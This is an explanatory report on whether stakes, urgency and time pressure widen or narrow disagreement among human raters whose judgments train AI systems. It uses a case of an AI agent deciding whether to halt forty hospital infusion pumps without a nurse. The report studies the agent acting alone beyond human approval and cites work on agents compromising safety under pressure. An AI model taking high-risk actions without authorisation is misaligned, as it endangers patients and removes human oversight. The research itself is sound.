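# How Stakes and Urgency Change the Spread of Human Moral Judgments About AI Actions

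## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgments. People called raters look at what a system did, or at several things it could do, and say which is better or how bad each one is. Training then makes the behaviour they favoured more likely. Raters often disagree on moral questions. It is much less clear whether they disagree more when lives are at risk, when the harm is only seconds away, or when they have to answer in a hurry.

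Developers can tolerate disagreement among raters over whether a chatbot's joke was rude more easily than disagreement over whether an agent should have cut off forty patients' medication, since training will push the agent toward some answer however the raters divided. The evidence on how stakes and urgency affect such disagreement comes from moral psychology, medicine, business ethics and machine learning. Most of the experiments compare average judgments, and few researchers have set out to measure the disagreement itself.

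### The infusion-pump case

An AI agent monitors a hospital's infusion pumps, which push drugs into patients' veins at a set rate. It detects a pattern in the readings that probably means the pumps are giving the wrong dose. It can halt the pumps itself. Should it do so without waiting for a nurse?

Hospitals already own machines that do something close to this. BD, a large pump maker, describes one in its *Pain Management Portfolio FAQs* (2016). The pump automatically stops an opioid infusion when the patient's breathing rate or blood oxygen falls below limits set by the hospital. The infusion stays stopped until a clinician deals with the alarm and the readings recover. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, sorted 8,532 registered trials of medical AI and found 184 in which the system can change a treatment without a person reviewing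 each decision. Most of those systems manage blood glucose, but in one trial an AI adjusts anaesthetic infusions during surgery with no anaesthesiologist involved in the decision.

The fault is also realistic. In October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that certain infusion sets, the tubing used with a pump, perform worse than their maker had disclosed. According to *FDA Updates BD Alaris Infusion Set Recall, Warns of Worse Pump Performance* (2026), staff may not recognise the tubing as the cause when a patient's condition changes.

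Halting the pumps is also risky, and an agent that stops forty of them on a false alarm could kill a patient who was in no danger. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction*, a notice about another company's pumps, lists interrupted infusions among the things that can cause serious injury or death. The harm depends on how long staff take to fix the interruption, how ill the patient is and how critical the drug is. With some drugs, almost any gap is dangerous. Norepinephrine keeps up the blood pressure of patients in shock, and Cour, Bénet and colleagues (2016), in *Predictors of haemodynamic instability during the changeover of norepinephrine infusion pumps*, note that merely switching from one pump to the next frequently destabilises these patients.

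Three features of the case can vary independently:

| Variable | Where it sits | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | In the case | One patient may get a rash | Forty patients may die |
| Urgency | In the case | Harm begins in an hour | Harm begins in ninety seconds |
| Time pressure | On the rater | No limit on answering | Eight seconds to answer |

**Stakes** are how much can be lost or saved in the case being judged. Going from one rash to forty possible deaths changes both the severity of the harm and the number of people harmed, and raters may respond differently to each.

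**Urgency** is how little time the agent has before harm occurs, and it changes what the agent can do. An agent with an hour can page a nurse to check the pumps, but one with ninety seconds can realistically only halt them or let them run. So a rater who approves of the halt at ninety seconds and disapproves at an hour needn't be inconsistent, or even alarmed, because the agent with an hour had a better option.

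**Time pressure** is a limit on how long the rater has to answer, regardless of how urgent the situation being judged is. A hospital ethics committee can spend a month judging an emergency that lasted ninety seconds, while a crowd worker can have eight seconds to judge a slow leak. The review *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) includes a 2011 study in which Suter and Hertwig compared people under an eight-second limit with people who had a three-minute delay.

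These settings give eight versions of the case, some of them odd. A rash that will appear in ninety seconds is urgent but trivial. If forty people will die in an hour, the harm is about as grave as hospital accidents get, but there is time to fetch someone.

The three variables might change the **spread** of judgments, meaning how far apart judgments of the same case lie. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses about the simplest measure possible. For each of 135 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where strangers judge who was at fault, it computes the share of verdicts on the minority side. This share runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 0.5, an even split. If 90 of 100 raters approve of halting the pumps, the spread is 0.1. If approval then falls to 10, the majority has reversed but the spread is still 0.1. So what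 most people think can change without any change in how much they disagree. Ratings on a scale need other measures.

### Who rates, and how ratings become a training target

Raters range from people recruited online to professional experts. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) recruited 100 people through an online platform and had each score 150 requests to an AI for harmfulness. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) used three certified psychiatrists to score 360 AI replies to people in distress. Developers have used both kinds of rater, and sometimes their own staff.

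Ratings usually shape an agent's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the process into four steps. In the pump example, raters first compare two records, one in which the agent halts the pumps and one in which it pages a nurse and waits, and pick the better one. If several raters have judged the same pair, the developer combines their answers, perhaps by majority. The developer then uses the combined answers to train a reward model, a second model that learns to score any output. Finally, the developer adjusts the agent so that its outputs score higher. Some methods skip the reward model and train the agent directly on the comparisons.

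The training target is the behaviour, or the distribution of judgments, that this procedure pushes the agent toward. If 55 of 100 raters prefer the halt and the developer uses the majority judgment, the target is to halt, and the label doesn't record the other 45 judgments.

Sometimes an AI does the rating. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced, people write down principles and a language model judges outputs against them. Human disagreement still affects the ratings, because people choose the principles and, as Coyne points out, the model learned what the words mean from human writing.

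Developers also differ over what raters are for, which affects how much spread anyone sees. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, as a representative assembly does, so that their verdict counts because of who they are. Raters clearly had the first role in OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT. The researchers wrote the instructions, settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In a project the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

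If a developer hires raters for agreement, a low spread in the training dataset may only reflect that selection. Discarding contested items also lowers the spread, because it removes the hard cases before anyone has counted them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice. The paper also questions a more basic assumption of RLHF, that each rater has a preference and the task captures it. People asked about something unfamiliar often make up an answer on the spot, and time pressure encourages snap judgments, so some of the spread in a dataset may come from raters with no settled view.

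### Three candidate answers

There are good reasons for three different predictions about how the spread of judgments will change as the harm in the pump case rises from one rash to forty deaths.

*The spread grows, because values conflict when much can be lost.* A rater who cares most about preventing harm and one who cares most about keeping nurses in charge can each give way when the case is a rash, but not when forty lives are at risk. The first sees forty people dying while a machine waits for permission, and the second sees a machine cutting off forty people's drugs, perhaps wrongly, without any human deciding to. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues fit this account, since they disagreed most over the high-severity cases. The paper attributes this to differences in their risk tolerance and in their views on how directive an AI should be.

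*The spread shrinks as stakes rise, because almost everyone condemns grave wrongs.* Li and colleagues marked the top of their harm scale with a request for help trafficking children across borders, an example that works because hardly anyone would defend it. Similarly, if forty patients will certainly die unless the pumps are halted, and halting them has no downside, almost no one would object to halting them.

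*Disagreement peaks somewhere between low and high stakes.* If people agree about both trifles and atrocities, they must disagree most about the cases in between. Li and colleagues found roughly this pattern. They wrote requests to match levels on a harm scale from 0 to 1, and ratings varied most for requests between 0.4 and 0.8.

The arguments that higher stakes widen the spread of judgments and that they narrow it conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different cases. Severity brings judgments together when it all lies on one side, as in trafficking, where no competing consideration has comparable weight. In the pump case, people may die whatever the agent does, and raising the stakes makes both possible mistakes worse. The effect of high stakes therefore depends heavily on whether the case is a plain wrong or a dilemma, and a study that mixes the two could find that the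 spread grows, shrinks or stays the same.

A middling harm score need not mean that a moderate amount is at stake, which complicates the result about the middle of the scale. One request that divided the raters was for the objects mentioned most often in academic writing on self-harm. The worst outcome there is somebody's death, but it is unclear who is asking and why. Raters may have disagreed because the request was ambiguous rather than because the stakes were moderate.

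It's also possible that stakes have no consistent effect, or that the three variables have different effects. For example, stakes might widen the spread while urgency narrows it.

### Disagreement about facts, values and entitlement

A single rating can reflect at least three kinds of disagreement. Two raters may share all their moral principles and still rate the halt 2 and 5 out of 5, while a matching rating of 2 doesn't show that they agree on anything else.

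Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether the dosing fault is real, how many of the forty patients are on norepinephrine, and how long a nurse would take to restart their pumps. Better information or more expertise would, in principle, settle much of this. Coyne uses nearly the same example, whether an AI has a medication dose right, as a clear case of raters supplying evidence about something that is true or false regardless of their opinion.

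Some of the disagreement is about values, and more information about the pumps won't resolve it. Two raters can accept the same estimates, say a 70% chance that the fault is real and a certain number of expected deaths from waiting and from halting, and still disagree. One may want the fewest expected deaths, while the other thinks it worse to kill a patient by stopping a drug than to let one die of a fault nobody caused on purpose.

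Some of the disagreement is about what the AI is entitled to do. A rater may think that halting was right but that the agent should not have made that decision itself. Hospital staff often talk this way. "We don't like autonomy here," one health-care interviewee says in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026). The governance proposal *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) sets out the rule that an agent, however capable, should have no more autonomy than its organisation is prepared to be accountable for. On this view, the opioid pump that stops itself is unobjectionable because the hospital chose the limits beforehand. If the AI agent stopped the pump on its own reading of the data, a rater could condemn that while approving of the automatic stop, even though the patient's prospects were the same.

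Entitlement is also the question that urgency complicates most. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends basing human approval requirements on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Cutting off forty patients' drugs is high-risk at the very least, so it calls for a human decision, but ninety seconds may not be enough time for one. Raters who accept the same principle could then disagree about whether it still applies in an emergency.

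Experts also disagree about entitlement. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues agreed least on whether replies kept to proper boundaries and were clear about the AI's limits. One gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5 on this item because the AI had seldom reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another thought a reply only had to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. The psychiatrists read the same replies but disagreed about how an AI in that position should behave.

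### Why findings about one variable do not carry over to another

Researchers often conflate stakes, urgency and time pressure, sometimes under a single name. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), for example, defines "urgency injection" as users stressing how severe the consequences of failure would be, which is a matter of stakes. Participants in the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence (*Proceedings*, 2026) preferred the term "urgency" to "time pressure" because a time limit only puts pressure on someone who needs longer than it allows. That is a fair point about eight-second limits, but "urgency" doesn't specify whether the actor or the judge is short of time.

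In video games, urgency in the story coincides with time pressure on the player. *ABHBench* (2026), a test of AI models built on the game *Detroit: Become Human*, cites a count in which 69.9% of the game's moral decisions come with a countdown. The countdown applies to both the character and the player, so if players choose differently under it, nobody can tell whether the story's urgency or their own time pressure caused the difference.

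In business ethics, Thomas Jones proposed in 1991 that moral issues vary in "moral intensity". Its six components include the size of the consequences, how soon they arrive, and how far society already agrees that the act is wrong. A score that adds up the components mixes stakes with urgency. Worse, it includes agreement, so it can't be used to find out whether intensity produces agreement. Experiments can be designed to separate the components. *Relative Importance Measurement of the Moral Intensity Dimensions* (2008) reports one that estimated the weight of each. The probability, size and immediacy of the effect counted most overall, but for about 15% of respondents social consensus mattered most.

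A finding about one variable may hold at only one level of another. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* summarises a 2014 study in which Trémolière and Bonnefon put people under time pressure and gave them sacrificial dilemmas, cases in which harming one person would save several. Time pressure made people more likely to refuse the sacrifice when it would save five, but made no difference when it would save five hundred.

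## How spread is measured, and how much of it is raters contradicting themselves

Two researchers can take the same ratings of the infusion-pump case, measure the spread in different ways, and reach opposite conclusions about whether high stakes widened it. Some common measures also change even when nobody has changed their opinion of any case.

### Measuring how far apart ratings lie

If seven of ten raters say the agent was right to halt the pumps and three say it was wrong, the share in the minority is 0.3. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For yes/no answers it equals p(1 − p), where p is the share who approve, so here it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Entropy measures how hard it is to guess a randomly chosen rater's answer. It is calculated by multiplying each answer's share by the base-2 logarithm of one over that share, then adding the results. The entropy here is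 0.88, compared with 0 for a unanimous panel and 1 for an even split. For yes/no answers, all three measures depend only on p, and they rise and fall together.

Entropy is more useful when the possible answers have no natural order. If five of the ten raters want the agent to halt the pumps, three want it to page a nurse and two want it to do nothing, the entropy is 1.49. Dividing by 1.58, the largest value possible with three answers, gives a normalised entropy of 0.94. *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models* (Falk and Lapesa, 2025) used a similar measure for disagreement about which moral values a text expresses, and found medium to high disagreement on more than half of the tweets in one dataset. But entropy ignores the distance between answers, so raters who split evenly between 1 and 5 on a five-point scale have the same entropy as raters who split evenly between 3 and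 4.

Ratings on a scale need a measure that takes distance into account. Suppose five raters judge the halt on a scale from 0 (certainly wrong) to 100 (certainly right), and give 30, 60, 60, 60 and 90. The mean is 60, and the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance from the mean, is 12. The variance is 360, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 19. Another five raters give 45, 45, 60, 75 and 75. Their mean absolute deviation is also 12, but their standard deviation is only 13, because squaring gives extra weight to ratings far from the mean. So if high stakes turn a broad, mild division into near-consensus with two strong dissenters, the standard deviation can rise while the mean absolute deviation stays the same.

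### Agreement relative to a baseline

Many studies report a reliability coefficient instead. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends replacing simple percentage agreement with Cohen's kappa for two raters, or with Krippendorff's alpha when there are more raters and not everyone has seen every item. This advice is sensible for checking a labelling task, but it can badly mislead researchers who want to know whether people disagree more when more is at stake.

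Kappa compares two raters' rate of agreement with the rate expected by chance, given how often each approves. Suppose two raters judge twenty pump incidents. Both approve of the agent's action in eight, both condemn it in eight, and they split on the other four, each approving two that the other condemns. They agree 80% of the time, chance would produce 50%, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Suppose they then judge twenty incidents in which halting was more plainly right. Both approve in sixteen, and they split on the other four in the same way. They still agree 80% of the time, but because each now approves in 90% of the incidents, chance would produce 82%, and kappa falls to −0.11.

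Krippendorff's alpha is one minus a ratio. The numerator is the average disagreement between ratings of the same case, and the denominator is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the dataset. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between cases. Both measures therefore depend on how different the cases are. In the invented example below, two raters score each of three pump cases from 1 to 5.

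| | Cases that differ a lot | Cases that are much alike |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the three cases | 1 and 2; 3 and 3; 4 and 5 | 2 and 3; 3 and 3; 3 and 4 |
| Average squared difference, same case | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Average squared difference, any two ratings | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Estimated variance between cases | 2.08 | 0.08 |
| Variance within cases | 0.33 | 0.33 |
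| Intraclass correlation | 0.86 | 0.20 |

The raters are exactly as far apart in both columns. Only the cases have changed, and both coefficients have collapsed.

The same thing happens with real ratings. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reports that raters shared more of their variance when the faces were more diverse, and also when they answered yes or no instead of using a multi-point scale. A study of stakes can easily run into this problem if it sorts cases into mild, moderate and grave and calculates an intraclass correlation for each group. Because the cases within a group resemble one another, the coefficient may be low in all three groups, and it will be lowest where the cases are most alike. Jafari and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.087 for psychiatrists' ratings of whether an AI kept to proper boundaries. That number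 alone doesn't show whether the psychiatrists disagreed widely or the AI's replies were nearly all the same.

Another measure, the standard deviation of the average labels across questions, can be above zero even when all raters agree. It comes from the literature on inconsistent judges, and Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) considered it in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, which examined labels for questions such as whether a sentence is plausible. The measure is 0.49 if raters unanimously call 60 of 100 sentences plausible, and 0.30 if they unanimously call 90 plausible. They therefore proposed calculating the standard deviation of the labels for each question and then the standard deviation of those numbers. The result is zero when everyone agrees, but it is also zero when every question splits the raters exactly in half. It is safer to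 calculate the spread for each case and then average it over the cases.

### Trends that come from the scale

With yes/no answers, the size of the majority determines the spread. If approval of the halt rises from 50% to 90% as more lives are at risk, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09. Raters do disagree less about whether to approve, but the change in approval already showed that.

A scale from 0 to 100 gives the spread more room to vary, though less as the mean approaches either end. For any rating x, x² is at most 100x, so the average of x² is at most 100m, where m is the mean rating. The variance is that average minus m², so it can't exceed m(100 − m). The standard deviation can therefore be as high as 50 when the mean is 50, but no higher than 30 when the mean is 90, or 14 when it is 98. Ratings reach these limits only if everyone answers 0 or 100, but even ordinary ratings bunch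 up near the ends. Two raters who think an act is terrible may both rate it 100, even if one feels far more strongly than the other.

A study in which average condemnation rises with severity could therefore find the most disagreement in the middle of the severity range, even if people's underlying opinions were equally far apart at every level. This may explain some of the hump that Li and colleagues found in harm ratings.

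Researchers can divide the standard deviation by the largest value possible for that mean, but this can reverse the result. For example, if ratings on a 0–100 scale have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20 in a low-stakes case, and a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 15 in a high-stakes case, the raw spread is smaller at high stakes, but as a share of the maximum it is larger (50% against 40%). The raw figure describes how far apart the recorded answers are, which a developer who averages them will have to deal with, while the adjusted figure is closer to a guess about what people would have said with more room at the top of the scale. A trend that appears in both figures is much more convincing than one that appears in only one, and choosing cases whose means are similar and well away from the ends of the scale is better still.

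### Strictness, ranking and inconsistency

Suppose Amara rates halting the pumps 20 when a rash is at stake and 70 when forty lives are at stake. Ben rates the same cases 40 and 90. They rank the cases the same way, but Ben is more lenient toward the agent. Carla rates them 60 and 30, because she would trust a machine with rashes but not with lives. A week later, Amara rates both cases again, having learned nothing new, and gives 35 and 60.

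These are three sources of spread. Ben and Amara differ in strictness, Carla ranks the cases differently, and Amara contradicts herself. The first two are between-rater disagreement and the third is within-rater inconsistency. If they are independent, their variances add up to the variance of a case's ratings. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made a similar division in their book on unwanted variation in professional judgment. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), an article that applies their division to cancer doctors, gives their formula: system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise². Level noise is differences in strictness, and pattern noise is everything else, including "occasion noise" from passing causes such as fatigue.

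Spread can grow even when raters' values differ no more than before. Suppose strictness contributes a variance of 100, ranking 200 and inconsistency 150, for a total of 450 and a standard deviation of 21.2. If high stakes double the variance from inconsistency and change nothing else, the standard deviation rises by 15%, to 24.5. The 2026 framework *From Ground Truth to Measurement* also separates differences in what raters believe is the right label from unreliability in how they express those beliefs.

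If each rater rates each case only once, no statistical method can separate Carla's unusual ranking from Amara's wavering, because both appear as ratings that strictness can't explain. Differences in strictness are also ambiguous, since Ben may give higher ratings because he approves more of the agent or just because he likes high numbers. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* therefore doesn't count differences in raters' overall averages as evidence of differences in taste.

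Inconsistency also limits how well raters can agree with one another. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of how dominant a face looked had a correlation of 0.62 with their own earlier ratings and 0.37 with other people's. Dividing 0.37 by 0.62 gives about 0.6, which is roughly what the correlation between raters would be if each rater were perfectly consistent. For judgments of a face's gender, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.79, which give about 0.9. So people do have different standards for dominance, but the raw correlation between raters makes the difference look larger than it is.

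### What happens when people answer again

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each, one death would save five people, and participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the agent should go ahead. The researchers changed the characters' names the second time so that fewer people would recognise the stories.

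On average, 49% of participants changed their rating of a given dilemma, by almost two points. For 14%, the rating crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The correlation between the two sessions averaged 0.66, the same as Helzer and colleagues found in 2017. If the ratings are about equally spread out in both sessions, this correlation is roughly the share of the variance between raters that lasts a week, so about a third of the spread on a typical dilemma came from raters' inconsistency.

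These results also show how a retest correlation can misrepresent the consistency of people's ratings. People were most consistent about the transplant dilemma, in which 30% changed their rating and 8% crossed the midpoint, yet Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong report its retest correlation as 0.61, the second lowest of the six. The footbridge dilemma had a correlation of 0.72, although 48% of people changed their rating. The most likely explanation is that ratings of the transplant dilemma bunched at one end of the scale, which left little stable variation and so lowered the correlation.

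The best evidence on choices between two options comes from a study of kidney allocation. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions were repeated in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. The researchers analysed 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, and measured stability as the share of times a person gave their own most common answer to a repeated question.

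In the second study, stability was 99% or higher for the three questions on which almost everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% for the three that divided people. On the divisive questions, individuals ranged from perfectly stable to no more stable than a coin toss. Only five of the 52 were perfectly stable on all six questions. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the instability. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice; on one question, they averaged 13.7 seconds for those answers and 9.1 for their usual ones. They were also less stable on close calls, where the two patients came out nearly equal on the weights that Boerstler and colleagues had inferred from all of that person's answers.

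The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much of the spread came from this wavering. For a yes/no question, the total variance p(1 − p) is the variance between people's own approval rates plus the average variance in each person's own answers. On one question the answers split 63% to 37%, which gives a total variance of 0.23. The mean and standard deviation of people's stability imply that about 0.10 of this, or 44%, came from people contradicting themselves. For the other two divisive questions, the figures are 39% and 42%. On the questions where almost everyone agreed, nearly all of the tiny spread was inconsistency, mostly slips by people who usually sided with the majority, and hardly anyone consistently dissented.

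Boerstler and colleagues also trained a statistical model on each session of each person's answers and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. On average, models of the same person on different days agreed on 80% of the pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73%. Some of this disagreement comes from error in the models, since even models of simulated participants who followed a fixed rule agreed only 89% of the time. Measured against that 89%, people disagreed with themselves a bit more than half as much as they disagreed with each other. The comparison probably understates the difference between people, because the models used to compare them were trained on all of each person's sessions.

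With only 52 people, these estimates are rough. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question, and did so more often when it involved more trade-offs. Of the 1,410 people who took part, these 404 kept returning and passed the attention checks, so people in general may well be less consistent.

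None of these experiments varied the stakes. Every kidney question was a matter of life and death, and every dilemma set one life against five. They show that inconsistency is a large part of the spread in grave cases, about a third for the dilemmas and 39% to 44% for the divisive kidney questions. They don't show whether that share would be smaller in trivial cases. It could be larger, if people don't bother to form a view about minor problems such as a rash.

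### The labels that flipped

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in data collected for AI alignment research. One person rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and an AI's friendly reply, as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave the highest possible harm rating to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and the lowest to a reworded version of it.

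We can learn little about moral judgment from the greeting, since hardly anyone has a settled view on how good a greeting is. Of 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, only four involved moral or political content. The rewording test, which used harm ratings from Li and colleagues' PLURIHARMS dataset, is more relevant. For three pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. But there were only three pairs, and one researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

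The paper's best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Raters in PLURIHARMS never saw the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by grouping requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They then compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of requests. Someone who gives very different ratings to two requests about self-harm counts as inconsistent on this measure, even if they did so because one request is from a worried parent and the other is plainly dangerous.

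The figure is also doubtful. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. PLURIHARMS raters scored 150 requests each, so 17 flips would be about 11%, and the published figure seems to come from adding the 17 and the 11 together. The paper also doesn't compare these results with a random half of the raters, and samples of five are small enough that some close verdicts would flip whichever half the researchers kept.

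The less disputable finding is that the more consistent half of raters judged requests about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the other half. The paper describes this as the shift that filtering produces, but dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much. Even so, a developer who filters raters on this measure makes the labels stricter as well as less noisy. The scale may partly explain the difference, because raters who put everything in a grave theme near 100 have little room to vary within it and so look consistent.

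### Changing an answer for a reason

A rater may change an answer for a good reason. Someone who thinks about the pump case for a week may realise that they had ignored the patients on norepinephrine, and it would be wrong to count their better answer as noise. If most changes were like this, within-rater inconsistency would be closer to learning than to noise, and later answers should get more weight.

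Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this by bringing 241 of their participants back for a third session. Those who had changed a rating between the first two sessions had about three times the odds of changing it again as those who hadn't, whereas people who change their minds for a reason should mostly stick to the new answer. Participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them accounted for only about 17% of the changes between the first two sessions. Scores on a test of open-minded thinking didn't predict who would change.

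This is good evidence that most of the changes had no reason behind them. However, people are often poor at explaining their own judgments, and someone who sees merit on both sides might have a reason for each switch. Views may also have been settling, since the correlation between the second and third sessions was 0.74, up from 0.66, although memory could explain the rise too.

The kidney data are harder to interpret. Keswani and colleagues found that many participants relied on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that future studies need to collect people's reasons. Whatever the cause, models trained on the answers had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable people than for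 the most stable.

### Testing for a change in spread

Most experiments on moral judgment compare averages with a model in which the standard deviation is the same in every condition. Such a model can't detect a change in spread, because it assumes there is none. The remedy is to let both the mean and the standard deviation depend on the condition. With stakes coded as 0 for low and 1 for high, the model has two equations:

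- mean rating = a + b × stakes
- logarithm of the standard deviation = c + d × stakes

The change in the average judgment is b. The change in spread, d, is on a log scale, so d = 0.095 means the standard deviation is 10% higher at high stakes. If raters judged each case more than once, the second equation can be split into two, one for the standard deviation between raters and one for the standard deviation of a single rater's repeated answers, which can differ from rater to rater. Williams, Martin and Rast (2021), in *Putting the individual into reliability*, point out that the ordinary intraclass correlation assumes everyone is equally inconsistent, and show how to test this assumption. The kidney studies suggest that it is far from true. If ratings cluster at the ends of the scale, a researcher should replace the normal distribution with one designed for bounded or ordered answers.

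Changes in spread are much harder to detect than changes in the average. With normally distributed ratings and n raters in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between the logarithms of the two standard deviations is about 1/√n. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference with a two-sided 5% test, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. A 10% rise in the standard deviation increases its logarithm by 0.0953, so detecting it requires about (2.8 / 0.0953)², or roughly 860, raters per group. Detecting a 5% rise requires about 3,300 per group. By comparison, detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations in the average, which psychologists usually call a small effect, requires about 390 per group.

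A typical study, with 100 raters in each group, has an 80% chance of detecting a change in spread only if the standard deviation rises by about a third. If a study of that size finds no difference, that is weak evidence that there isn't one.

Inconsistency makes the problem worse. Suppose that a third of the variance is inconsistency, as with the dilemmas, and that high stakes leave it unchanged while pushing people's settled views 10% further apart. The standard deviation of the ratings then rises by less than 7%, and the number needed per group more than doubles, to about 1,860. A few extreme outliers would raise that number further.

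### An experiment that would separate the three variables

The infusion-pump case has eight versions, with stakes, urgency and time pressure each low or high. An experiment on all eight would need many other scenarios, since a result from one story might apply only to pumps. Suppose there are 24 scenarios, each written in four versions that combine low or high stakes with low or high urgency. Each rater sees every scenario in only one version, with six scenarios per version, so that nobody can compare versions and adjust their answers to match. Across all raters, every scenario appears in every version. Half of the raters, chosen at random, have a few seconds to answer, and the other half have no time limit.

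Everyone then rates the same 24 cases again after one week and after two weeks. These repeats are needed to tell whether a change in spread means that people moved apart or that they became less sure of themselves. A short deadline could plausibly make people less sure without moving them apart. Raters who remember their earlier answers might look more consistent than they are, but this may not be a serious problem. In *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, an experiment on ratings of images, correcting for memory changed the estimated variation only slightly. Ratings may also drift as people get used to the task, so the analysis should include a term for the session, as the statistical model in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* does for repeated viewings.

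High-stakes versions are likely to be longer and more complicated, and Falk and Lapesa found that complicated texts produce more disagreement by themselves. In the tweets they studied, features of the text accounted for about 18% of the variation in disagreement. The versions should therefore match in length and difficulty. Urgency can also change the agent's options, because an agent with an hour to spare can fetch a nurse. To remove that difference, every version could state that no one can reach the ward in time. A separate group of raters could see versions without that sentence, which would show how much of urgency's effect comes from losing the option. The raters' clock should start only after they have read the case, because otherwise the deadline would measure reading speed. The study should count missed deadlines as a result, since the raters who miss them may be the ones who found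 the case hardest.

Besides rating the halt from 0 to 100, raters would estimate the chance that the dosing fault was real and say whether the agent was entitled to act alone. If both the ratings and the estimates spread out at high stakes, some of the disagreement may be about facts.

The time-pressure comparison is between different people, so by the calculation above it would need about 1,720 raters to detect a 10% rise in spread. Having each rater judge 24 cases would reduce that number, by an amount that depends on whether the same people tend to be outliers from case to case. Dropouts would increase the number of people to recruit. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong ended with 241 usable participants from 461 recruits, and Keswani and colleagues with 404 from 1,410. At those rates, getting 1,720 complete sets of answers would take between 3,300 and 6,000 recruits.

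## Whether people disagree more as the harm gets more severe

Without an experiment like that, the best evidence comes from studies in which researchers recorded both how severe each case was and how much raters disagreed about it. Most of these researchers were studying other questions, so some of the answers require simple calculations from their published figures. The studies give little reason to think that severity by itself increases or reduces disagreement. It seems to matter more whether a severe case involves conflicting considerations.

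### The hump in harm ratings

Li and colleagues came closest to plotting spread against severity. They found that disagreement peaked between 0.4 and 0.8 on their harm scale, whether measured by the variance or the entropy of the ratings.

The drop in disagreement above 0.8 is weak evidence that people agree more about the gravest harms, because it comes from only four or five requests. The researchers wanted borderline cases, so they aimed to put 24% of the 150 requests at level 0.5 and only 1% at each end of the scale. That makes 36 requests at the midpoint, three at level 0.9 and one or two at level 1.0. All 100 people rated every request, so the variance for any single request is fairly precise, but the requests above 0.8 are too few to represent grave harms in general, and replacing one could change the shape of the curve. The drop below 0.4 is better supported because it comes from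 about 27 requests.

The raters also scored six requests that the researchers added as a quality check. The three plainly dangerous ones, including one for skyscrapers that would be easy to destroy with a car bomb, averaged 92 out of 100. The three plainly harmless ones, including one for help with a résumé, averaged 7. If the published margins of error describe the 100 raters' individual averages, those averages had a standard deviation of about 14 points for the dangerous requests and 13 for the harmless ones. On that reading, raters disagreed about as much on the dangerous requests as on the harmless ones, and in both cases the spread was about half the maximum possible given the mean. But all six requests are extreme cases, because each is either very harmful or very harmless and has an unmistakable purpose.

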